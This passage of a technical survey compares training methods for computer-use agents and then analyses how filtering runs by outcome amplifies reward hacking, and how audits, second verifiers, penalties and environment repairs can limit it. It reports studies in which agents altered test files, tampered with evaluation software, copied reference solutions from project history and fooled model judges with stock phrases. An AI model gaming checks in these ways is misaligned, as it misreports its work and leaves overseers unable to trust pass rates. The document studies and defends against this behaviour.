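| Training | WebVoyager, 4B / 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B / 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% / 25.6% | 18.1% / 20.8% | 16.7% / 12.2% |
| Filtered cloning | 29.7% / 31.8% | 26.4% / 23.6% | 23.7% / 26.9% |
| Rule-based GRPO | 34.7% / 33.8% | 27.8% / 25.0% | 29.9% / 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% / 43.2% | 34.7% / 30.6% | 28.8% / 28.2% |

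On WebVoyager, the methods ranked in the same order at both model sizes, and PRO-CUA led rule-based GRPO by 7.7 and 9.4 points. The order is less clear elsewhere. On Online-Mind2Web, rule-based GRPO beat PRO-CUA with the smaller model, and cloning beat rule-based GRPO with the larger one. The Mind2Web-Live scores all match whole numbers of tasks out of 72, so cloning and rule-based GRPO were one task apart at each size. PRO-CUA led there by five tasks with the smaller model and four with the larger.

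WebVoyager is also the benchmark closest to the training tasks, which another team had derived from it. GPT-5 judged whether each run succeeded. If language models tend to rate the same actions as sensible, an agent trained on one model's judgements might have an advantage when another model grades its runs.

Cloning improved all six scores here but slightly lowered the score in Lu and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that these agents collected fresh runs ten times. Another may be that they started from general vision-language models, while UI-TARS-1.5 had already been trained extensively in computer use and probably had less to learn from its own successful runs.

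The source of the runs can matter as much as the method. WebSTAR-7B, trained by cloning the filtered steps of a stronger agent, scored 47.0% on WebVoyager, higher than either PRO-CUA model, but only 17.0% on each of the other two benchmarks. It used a different base model, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a method's ranking can depend on the benchmark.

### EvoCUA's successive gains

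Xue and colleagues report how much each stage of EvoCUA's training added to its OSWorld score, in percentage points:

| Stage, in order | EvoCUA-32B | Version built on OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Improved set of actions | +4.84 | not used |
| Initial training | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Filtered cloning | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| DPO on single steps | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Second round of cloning and DPO | +1.90 | +1.82 |

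The scores are too close to show that DPO is better for the first model or cloning for the second. With 369 tasks, the 0.08-point difference on EvoCUA-32B amounts to less than a third of one task, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Xue and colleagues also found that scores varied between evaluations even with random sampling switched off, because of network delays and small differences in how the screen was drawn.

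The main problem is that DPO started from a model already trained with cloning, and more repetitions wouldn't fix that. Suppose cloning alone would add 3 points and DPO alone would add 5, but 2 points of each gain come from fixing the same mistakes. Each method would add 3 points if cloning came first, but DPO would add 5 and cloning only 1 if DPO came first. A fair ranking would need both methods to start from the same checkpoint, with the same runs and training budget.

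The stages also used different data. Cloning used the agent's own passing runs, while many of DPO's preferred responses were corrections written by another model. A developer who skipped DPO could have done more cloning instead. The three rounds of cloning without DPO described earlier added 8.12 points to an early OpenCUA-72B agent. That is close to the 8.85 points from initial training, cloning and DPO together, though the two experiments used different amounts of data.

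In Xue and colleagues' work, DPO added about three points after cloning on two different models, which suggests that the failed runs contained something useful that cloning had missed. Lu and colleagues' DPO agent got no such benefit. This may be because Xue and colleagues compared single steps from matching situations instead of random whole runs, but the two studies also used different starting models and amounts of data.

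### Objectives compared on one fixed log

None of these computer-use experiments trained cloning, DPO and GRPO on one frozen set of runs. Oh and colleagues came close to this in mathematics, where they trained every method on the same store of eight solutions per problem. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
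|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Cloning of correct solutions | 40.8% | 45.7% | 29.0% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| DPO with a cloning term | 45.3% | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| KTO | 46.2% | 46.4% | 29.3% |
| Rewards of +1 and −1 | 46.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| The same, with projected probabilities | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

The results depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, every method that learned from wrong solutions did much better than cloning, and DPO beat it by seven points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPO and cloning were almost equal. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hardly changed under any method, and Oh and colleagues note that it generally benefits less from further mathematical training.

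The cloning term, which is commonly used to counter falling probabilities in DPO, lowered the average by 2.6 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and made little difference with the other two models. In a smaller test on code generation, DPO and signed rewards performed almost equally. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO averaged 40.3% and signed rewards 40.8%. With the Llama model, DPO averaged 26.1% and signed rewards 26.0%.

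The last method in the table did best on all three models, though Oh and colleagues designed it. They tried many settings for the competing methods, so poor tuning of those methods is unlikely to explain its lead. They also repeated the main experiment three times on Qwen3-4B-Base.

Like the 24-run example, this log has eight attempts per task and one mark per attempt. The finding most likely to carry over is that failed attempts can contain a lot of useful information, though the benefit varies by model. The exact ranking of the methods probably won't carry over, because a mathematics solution is one continuous text, while a desktop run depends on how the machine responds to each action.

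### Stored data and fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the training data while keeping DPO's objective the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with answers marked right or wrong. In the offline version, the original model generated all the responses. In the others, they replaced the model generating the responses with a newer copy at regular intervals.

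| Method | Sampling model updated | MATH-500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO | Every 100 training updates | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO | Every 10 training updates | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO | Every training update | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | Every training update | 58.1% | 38.8% |

Moving from stored to fully fresh data raised DPO's scores by 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.2 points on NuminaMath. Switching from DPO on fresh data to GRPO lowered the scores by 0.6 and 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points for MATH-500 and 0.4 to 0.6 for NuminaMath. In this experiment, the age of the data mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

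This makes the desktop comparison harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues' GRPO agent scored 3.6 points higher than their DPO agent, and fresher data alone could plausibly explain that gap. The data didn't have to be completely fresh, since updating the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. On desktops, this would let a developer collect runs in large batches.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried comparing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of picking one pair at random, but this made no substantial difference. Adding a cloning term didn't help either, because the preferred responses weren't losing much probability even without it.

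The closest equivalent for cloning is an experiment in Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which used synthetic counting problems with whole-number answers. The cloning runs used a fixed store of 192 attempts per problem, all from the original Qwen3-4B-Base, while GRPO sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps. For each of three sets of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for cloning but used only one recipe for GRPO, so that poor tuning of cloning could not explain a win for GRPO.

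The original model answered 67.3% of the test problems correctly when it always chose the most probable next token. Cloning scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training problems, and GRPO between 74.3% and 78.8%. GRPO led by 8.4 points with easy training problems and by 9.2 with a mixture, and both methods had the same number of attempts in these two comparisons. Its lead was 10.9 points when training used only problems that the original model sometimes solved.

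Cloning barely changed the score, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment. It did raise accuracy under random sampling, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run that rewarded the model only for stating an answer within the length limit, right or wrong, raised this accuracy to 60.3%. Cloning's gain may therefore have come mostly from the model learning the answer format.

The store also contained few correct solutions to hard problems. In the mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions. Chaudhry didn't cap the number of solutions per problem, and says that a cap might have narrowed the gap. GRPO gained most on hard problems, where it raised accuracy from 29.0% to as much as 58.0%.

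To test the effect of fresher data, Chaudhry ran three rounds of cloning, each with new attempts from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. That figure is approximate because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The experiment also used only three updates, far fewer than GRPO's 300. Chaudhry cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which cloning came close to GRPO when it sampled from the current model at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems.

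The other 7.7 points have several causes. GRPO updated its data more often, but it also learned from failures, compared attempts at the same problem, had more attempts in total and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry doesn't separate these effects.

GRPO made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve more kinds of problem. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original model could already solve 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Desktop agents may have less to gain from GRPO. UI-TARS-1.5 passed only 128 (35%) of OSWorld's 369 tasks at least once in 16 attempts. If GRPO mainly turned occasional passes into regular ones, the agent's score could not rise much above 35%.

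Research on software agents provides some evidence on using failures during live training. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that restores the code after a failed repair, then lets the agent try again with the failed patch and the verifier's feedback in its prompt. GRPO compares the first and second attempts together. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an agent trained this way solved 41.7% on the first attempt, compared with 38.9% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. With up to two attempts, they solved 52.8% and 48.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

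Training can work well without fresh data. Oh and colleagues' offline method reached 73% on MATH-500 in about three hours, including one hour to generate the data. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score on the same hardware. The offline method's stored solutions came from the original version of the same model, so they matched it well at the start. A desktop log would also have missing screens, but collecting new runs would take far more resources than in mathematics.

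### Credit for single steps

In PRO-CUA's tests of the 4B model on WebVoyager, rule-based GRPO scored 34.7% and the full method scored 42.4%. Replacing GRPO's matching rule with step-by-step rewards from a process reward model, while still using only screens from passed runs, raised the score to between 36.6% and 36.8%. The new rewards therefore seem to account for about two points of the 7.7-point gain, and most of the rest probably came from adding screens from failed runs.

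*PRO-CUA* attributes its advantage to the source of the reward. The breakdown suggests that the process reward model helped mainly by making the failed runs usable, and less by scoring actions more accurately.

Rule-based GRPO also scores individual steps, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of step rewards over a single score for the whole run. *ComputerSD* provides a more relevant comparison, between an agent given token-by-token guidance during live training and one trained with GRPO using only the final outcome. On the trained categories, the two were almost equal, at 47.5% and 48.2%. On the held-out categories, the guided agent scored 27.5% and the GRPO agent 21.6%. More detailed feedback may help an agent learn skills that apply beyond its training tasks, but the guidance also gave the agent information that the final outcome doesn't contain.

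The same difficulty affects comparisons of preference pairs. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DPO, its average score was 44.2% with pairs of single reasoning steps and 47.9% with pairs of whole solutions. But the step pairs came from an existing dataset, while the model had written the whole solutions itself. The loss from using another model's responses may have outweighed any benefit from comparing single steps.

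*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies step credits to a fixed log of unfiltered runs from agents that call software tools. It weights each action by an estimate of how much that action contributed, using a single batch of runs and no task verifiers. The paper reports that this recovers useful training signal from runs that filtering would discard.

Sharifullin and colleagues used the same fixed log to train a small network to look up insurance rules with whole-run and step-level DPO. The logged runs had three to eight steps, but the test allowed up to 20. Of the two, only step-level DPO could handle runs longer than those in the log. It took an average of 10.6 steps, while cloning and an older offline method called conservative Q-learning always used all 20. These three methods were equally accurate, so a comparison of desktop agents should report the number of steps as well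 as the pass rate.

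## How filtering by outcome selects for shortcuts, and how to limit it

Pass rates can rank training methods only if a pass means the agent did the task. A shortcut also earns a pass, and an agent can learn to repeat it, unlike a random verifier error. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. Researchers usually call the result reward hacking. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because keeping only the passed runs is enough to make a rare shortcut more common in the training data.

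### The selection effect

Suppose a share q of an agent's runs takes a shortcut that always passes, and the other, honest runs pass with probability p. Shortcuts then make up this share of the kept runs:

q / (q + (1 − q)p)

If q is 2% and p is 10%, 1,000 runs include 20 shortcuts, all of which pass, and 980 honest runs, of which 98 pass. Shortcuts therefore make up 20 of the 118 kept runs, or 17%. If p is 50%, 490 honest runs pass and their share falls to 4%.

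If the agent clones these runs, collects new ones and repeats the process, each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1/p. With p at 10%, the results are:

| Policy | Runs that take the shortcut | Verifier's pass rate | Honest successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 12% | 9.8% |
| After one round | 17% | 25% | 8.3% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 70% | 3.3% |
| After three rounds | 95% | 96% | 0.5% |

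A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think training had gone very well. If p is 50%, the odds of the shortcut only double each round, and the shortcut reaches 14% of runs after three rounds.

The table assumes cloning copies the agent's mix of strategies perfectly but leaves p at 10%. This could happen if each round used new tasks on which the shortcut still worked but earlier honest solutions didn't help. If the first round also raised p to 30%, the second would bring shortcuts to 40% of runs instead of 67%. If the agent repeated the same tasks and reproduced its honest successes as reliably as its shortcuts, every run would pass and shortcuts would stay at 17% of runs.

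If the shortcut passes with probability r and honest effort passes with probability p, each round multiplies the odds of using the shortcut by r/p, so a shortcut that works less often than honest effort becomes rarer.

The formula counts runs, but the model trains on individual steps. If 17% of runs take a 5-step shortcut and the rest take an honest 30-step route, the shortcut runs supply only about 3% of the step examples. But each run supplies one example on the screen where the two routes separate, so 17% of the examples there teach the shortcut.

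Shortcuts, like random false positives, make up a larger share of the passes on hard tasks than on easy ones. If p is 50% on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, shortcuts make up 6% of all kept runs but 17% of the passes on hard tasks. Weighting all tasks equally raises the overall share to 10%.

### What each method does with a shortcut

Cloning gives a shortcut the same weight as an honest success and trains the agent to reproduce both.

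In DPO, a shortcut that always passes can appear only as the preferred response. If pairs are random and p is 10%, a shortcut is preferred to an honest failure in 17% of them, and training on those pairs makes the sound steps in the failed run less likely. Pairs of single steps may be worse, because if EvoCUA's method compares a failed run with one that took a shortcut, the first step where they differ may be where the failed run chose the honest route.

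GRPO reinforces shortcuts most strongly on tasks where runs without them fail. If one of task C's eight runs had passed by a shortcut, that run's advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the seven failures would have had −0.38. An agent that takes the shortcut in 2% of its runs would produce at least one such pass in 15% of groups of eight. If it can't pass the task any other way, only those groups provide any training signal, and all of it favours the shortcut. On task A, where every run passes, a run that takes the shortcut gets zero advantage, but cloning would still copy it.

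Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues tested which false positives a policy learns to exploit. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, as the r/p rule predicts for a model that already gets most answers right.

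### Shortcuts in benchmarks and training tasks

On OSWorld's impossible tasks, agents that ran out of steps could get undeserved passes because some evaluation software declared failure for them. Lu and colleagues' stricter scoring, OSWorld Hard, forbids this. It lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score by 5.3 points, or about 20 tasks, more than a fifth of the agent's passes. An older version of the agent fell from 15.6% to 11.3%. ARPO still improved UI-TARS-1.5 by 5.6 points under the stricter scoring, compared with 6.4 under the original. The agents hadn't learned this shortcut, since the software declared failure for them, but cloning a log recorded under the old rule could teach an agent to wander until its steps ran out and then declare failure.

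Model judges can give credit for work that only looks finished. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers for assistants that use simulated phone apps, on the 450 hand-labelled runs mentioned earlier. A language model alone had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half the runs it passed were failures. Together with its other scores, this implies that it passed about a third of all failed runs. The full verifier checks every action that changes the system against a reference solution. It uses a language model only for flexible text, with extra safeguards against attempts to manipulate the judgement. Its precision was 0.99, and it passed 95% of the successful runs.

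A model trained against a judge it can fool may learn to produce useless outputs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Many training tasks are faulty. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic tasks for agents that work by typing commands. More than 60% had at least one quality problem, such as a weak verifier or a check that didn't match the instruction. They removed these tasks, then removed any that GPT-5.4 failed twice. On two benchmarks, training on the remaining 3,500 or so gave average gains 106% and 30% larger than training on the full collection. Their method also penalised repetitive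 loops, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement, and they acknowledge that it keeps some faulty tasks and removes some sound ones.

### Which shortcuts lead to passes

Not every attempted shortcut works. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed the runs of a coding agent on its training tasks. The agent passed 60.0% overall. The table gives pass rates for runs with several suspicious behaviours. The last column applies the selection formula to estimate how common each would be after filtering:

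| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |

Filtering would make the first two behaviours slightly more common and the others less common, but more than 1 in 20 of the kept runs would still show tampering. The developers had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked network access where the task didn't need it, which probably explains why searching the history helped so little. The pass rates also don't prove cause and effect, because an agent may resort to tampering only on tasks it is already failing.

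In less protected environments, shortcuts can account for most passes. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from coding, terminal and tool-use benchmarks. They counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an improper method and that the method had affected the grade. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved finding the reference solution, especially in the project's history.

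These figures show that a more capable teacher doesn't necessarily produce runs with fewer violations, but they can't be used to rank the models by honesty because the settings varied between models. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of those 13, Fable 5's passes had included a violation. Choosing the teacher by pass rate would therefore have favoured the model that took more shortcuts.

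### When the command line is a shortcut

Desktop agents often have a less obvious way to complete a task than using the interface. On task C, an agent can join the two .csv files with a terminal command instead of opening a spreadsheet program. The instruction doesn't prescribe a method, so this is good work if the resulting file is right, and it is often faster and more reliable than clicking.

Using the terminal becomes a shortcut if the agent satisfies the checking script without doing the job. For example, it might write a new file containing only the rows that the script inspects. On task B, it might change the line spacing by rebuilding the document and lose the user's images. Reading the stored answer or altering the check is a shortcut whichever interface the agent uses. A useful test is whether the result would still satisfy someone who inspected the whole machine and knew how the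 agent had produced it.

The instruction can also make the method part of the task. If a user asks for help inside a spreadsheet program or forbids terminal access, an agent that ignores that condition hasn't done what the user wanted. *OSWorld-Pro* assigns a specific application to every subgoal, so its tasks specify more of the method than OSWorld's do.

Even legitimate command-line work can distort a training set. Suppose 20% of runs use the terminal and pass 90% of the time, while the rest use the interface and pass 30% of the time. Terminal runs make up 43% of the kept set. A developer who wants an agent that can operate unfamiliar software would lose much of the relevant practice. Microsoft dealt with a similar problem by banning complicated web addresses in Fara-1.5's training runs. The simplest remedy is to record each run's route and filter or cap the routes separately. Labelling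 good terminal runs "wrong route for this training set" also keeps them out of the rejected examples.

### Does training create shortcuts or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning itself. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe one view that a trained model inherits its shortcuts from the base model, and another that training amplifies shortcuts, sometimes until they replace real work. For the first view, they cite a preregistered experiment by Zhang, in which most of the wrong programs that passed after training were ones the base model already produced. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests in that experiment inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

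In theory, a trained agent inherits the share of shortcuts among its passing responses. This follows from the KL-regularised objective used to derive DPO, under which the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(R/β) and then rescales. All passing responses have R = 1, so they get the same factor. If shortcuts are 17% of a task's passes before training, they are still 17% afterwards. This result applies when the agent reproduces its honest successes as reliably as its shortcuts.

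Real training takes small steps on one set of weights shared by all tasks, so learning on one task affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this in a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. They kept the number of errors constant but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

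Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. Because the problems share a model, rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely. Training on other tasks therefore discourages the model from exploiting a flaw in one task's script, but not a flaw that works on every task. The difference between the two cases disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

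The increase to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. GRPO clearly amplified shortcut use, to 66 percentage points above the starting level. The learning rate also affected whether shortcut use grew or shrank. The paper suggests that differences in how widely a shortcut works might explain the conflicting studies, but it doesn't test this on a full-size language model.

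Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found that the effect of training also depends on how many accepted responses are wrong at the start. In a simple simulated task, training improved both reward and correctness when 10% were wrong. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning while reward kept rising.

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can't be described strictly as either creating shortcuts or amplifying them. It can reward a shortcut only after the agent has sampled it, but it can then make a rare behaviour the usual one. For a desktop agent, the worst combination is probably a task it seldom completes without a shortcut and a grading flaw it can exploit on many tasks, such as a model judge that accepts the same misleading final screen everywhere.

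### Shortcuts inherited from filtered data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed shortcuts from a filtered dataset into later GRPO training. In each puzzle, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. It can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the problem or the test. The researchers could always calculate the true answer but kept it out of training.

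They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these (some 190) had passed by a shortcut. o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution. Because it passed nearly every puzzle, the filter hardly changed the share of shortcuts. If its honest pass rate had been 10%, the same frequency of cheating would have made shortcuts about 11% of the kept set.

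Without the cloning stage, two of eight models learned shortcuts during GRPO, and the others improved at the puzzles. The researchers then cloned the filtered solutions into the six models that had not learned shortcuts and repeated GRPO. After cloning, all six still took almost no shortcuts, so a developer testing them at that stage would have found almost nothing wrong. During GRPO, however, shortcuts rose to 80–90% of attempts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

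Another test varied the share of shortcut examples while keeping the dataset at 2,000 examples. The models began cheating sooner with 10% or 20% shortcuts than with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B's final cheating rate was about 19% with 5% shortcuts and 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B's reached about 80% in every case, so for that model the share of shortcuts affected only how soon cheating began.

The cloned data also influenced the kind of shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the test, while a model that had discovered cheating through GRPO alone changed the puzzle's target number. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's shortcut rate among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any training to 38% at the end. There it wrote the expected answers into the code instead. The agents didn't operate screens and could see and edit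 their own tests, so the exact rates won't carry over to desktops.

### Honest results with suspicious reasoning

Removing every shortcut may not be enough if the remaining runs contain reasoning about shortcuts. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests, even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, then trained the model on them without that prompt.

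The trained model took more shortcuts on new problems of the same kind. Leaving the prompt in the training data made shortcuts less common. In half of the honest solutions, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. The model seems to have learned to think about the tests in this way without being prompted to.

In the discussion below the post, the researchers confirmed that the dataset had only 146 examples, so they could check many by hand. They found and removed two or three shortcuts that the automatic judge had missed. Training other models on the same data increased shortcuts in GPT-4o but reduced them in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. Even so, every model took more shortcuts than when the prompt stayed in. One reader suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the explanation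 more directly. The researchers agreed but hadn't done it. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models take shortcuts.

The finding is still relevant to methods that guide an agent with a hint, then remove it from the training example. Hints should explain the task without mentioning the check. A developer can also search the thoughts in passed runs for references to the verifier and mask or discard those steps.

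### Removing shortcuts before training

When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the shortcuts before cloning, shortcuts stayed near zero throughout the same GRPO training. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles without shortcuts, the highest result of any approach they tried. Warnings in the prompt also suppressed shortcuts, but they reduced the number of puzzles the model solved without them, and a strict warning reduced it to zero.

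That filter relied on an exact check against the true answer, which is rarely available for desktop logs. It is more practical to repair the environment so that the agent has no permission to change the verifier and the machine doesn't contain the expected result.

Blocking the route an agent used may not be enough. In one repair described by Luo and colleagues, a patch stopped the recorded shortcut, but the agent could still get the same hidden information another way. They recommend replaying the old run, letting the agent make fresh attempts and auditing any new passes. In their three case studies, no attempt reached the protected information after the final patches, and every new pass was legitimate. If the agent only fails after a patch, that shows the shortcut is closed, but the developer still needs a legitimate pass to confirm that the task is possible.

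The Qwen Team both checked task quality and monitored the agent's behaviour. Across three coding benchmarks, passes obtained by shortcuts fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The comparison doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

### A second verifier

A second verifier can remove shortcuts that the training verifier accepts. If it catches a share d of them and wrongly rejects a share f of legitimate passes, it multiplies the odds that a kept run uses a shortcut by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With d at 80% and f at 10%, the share of shortcuts in the kept set would fall from 17% to 4%.

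Using two verifiers works only if they have different weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Adding another model that reads the same screenshots may therefore help little. Combining a screenshot judge with a file check is more promising, as is using a verifier that can inspect the live machine.

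*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a verifier by Cui and colleagues that makes read-only queries and raised accuracy on OSWorld-Verified runs from 84.7% to 92.9%. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a trained verifier that decides which conditions to inspect and when to stop. It shares the name VeriCUA with the system described earlier but is separate from it. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's agreement with OSWorld's official scripts from 73.7% to 82.0% of runs. Using the verifier to reward an agent raised success on 74 held-out multi-application tasks by 5.4 percentage points, or four tasks.

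For an old log, such a verifier can inspect only what the developer saved, because repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the final state.

Once a developer uses the second verifier to select training data, the agent can learn to exploit that verifier's errors too. For an independent measure, the developer needs another verifier that is not used in training, including for choosing which runs to keep.

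### Human audits of passes on hard tasks

Reviewers can find shortcuts faster by auditing passes on hard tasks than by auditing all runs at random. In the original example, 2% of all runs take the shortcut, but those runs make up 17% of the passes on a hard task. Reviewing 17 of those passes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one shortcut. On tasks with an honest pass rate of 50%, reviewers would need to check about 75 passes for the same chance. Sudden jumps in a task's pass rate and unusually short runs are also worth checking.

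Moya and colleagues prove that some outside evidence of this kind is necessary. If some of the accepted responses in a log were wrong, the verifier would still have given the same marks, so training would have proceeded in the same way and produced the same log. A program with access only to the responses, the marks and the model's internal quantities therefore can't tell whether the accepted responses were right. Collecting more marks from the same verifier doesn't help. A person who inspects the document and knows what the user wanted adds information that the marks lack.

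They then used audits to correct the training itself. With g as the usual direction for increasing reward, the corrected direction is:

g − λP∇p_audited

Here p_audited is the probability of responses that an audit has identified as shortcuts, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of the correction along g, so the correction doesn't slow the rise in the overall pass rate at that moment. If the verifier never rejects correct work, any probability the correction takes from shortcuts goes to correct responses.

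One experiment trained a 500-million-parameter model to replace digits by a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a misleading hint that would pass this check. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

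The audits gave perfect labels, which people reviewing desktop runs would not. Luo and colleagues had two people label 39 runs, and they agreed on whether a pass was earned in 34. In the other five, the same reviewer was always harsher. Auditing also takes substantial work. In a batch of 864 runs with a 40% pass rate, auditing a quarter of the passes means reviewing 86 runs, and online training needs many batches, whereas a fixed log has to be audited only once.

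### Subgoal checks

Checks on intermediate subgoals can expose a run that reaches an acceptable final state without doing the work. *OSWorld-Pro* has an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, and most depend on earlier ones. People labelled every step of the sample runs. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the human figure of 95.6%. It cost about 80 cents per run.

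However, small errors accumulate over a task. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would get all nine or so subgoals right in only 57% of runs. It was also much worse than people at identifying impossible subgoals, labelling 5% of the cases infeasible while people labelled 15%. That is a serious weakness on tasks where declaring failure is the right answer.

Claude Opus 5, one of the best agents tested, scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are different and longer, so the gap doesn't show how often the agent took shortcuts. To estimate that, a developer would have to score the same runs with both the subgoal checks and the final script.

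Training can also reward subgoals directly. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* cites a method that roughly doubled success on hard tasks by rewarding milestones. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards at too many points encourage reward hacking. For example, an agent might repeatedly open and close the right window if each opening earned a reward.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested both possibilities on a task where a model had to cite the features behind a decision. An exact reward for the explanation raised the average score from 0.73 to 0.87. Rewarding only the final outcome gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps. But when the researchers weakened the explanation verifier, one model learned to cite eight features when three were enough, because the weaker verifier didn't penalise extra features.

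With a stored log, it is safer to use subgoal checks to filter runs than to award extra points. A reviewer should look at any passing run that misses several subgoals, since the agent may have found a better route that the list doesn't cover.

### Shortcut runs as rejected examples

Once an audit has identified a shortcut, the developer can train against it. In DPO, the developer can use the shortcut run as the rejected response and an honest pass on the same task as the preferred one. This reverses the preference that the verifier's marks would have created. The hardest tasks may have no honest pass to use, but KTO can use the shortcut run alone, as an undesirable example. None of these experiments tested shortcut runs as rejected responses in DPO, and likelihood displacement could move the lost probability to a different shortcut.

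In GRPO, the developer can lower the reward for shortcuts instead. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward when the model took a shortcut. All three penalties brought the shortcut rate below 20%, larger ones worked better, and honest performance continued to improve. The shortcut rate also fell on new programming problems, with the largest drop on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

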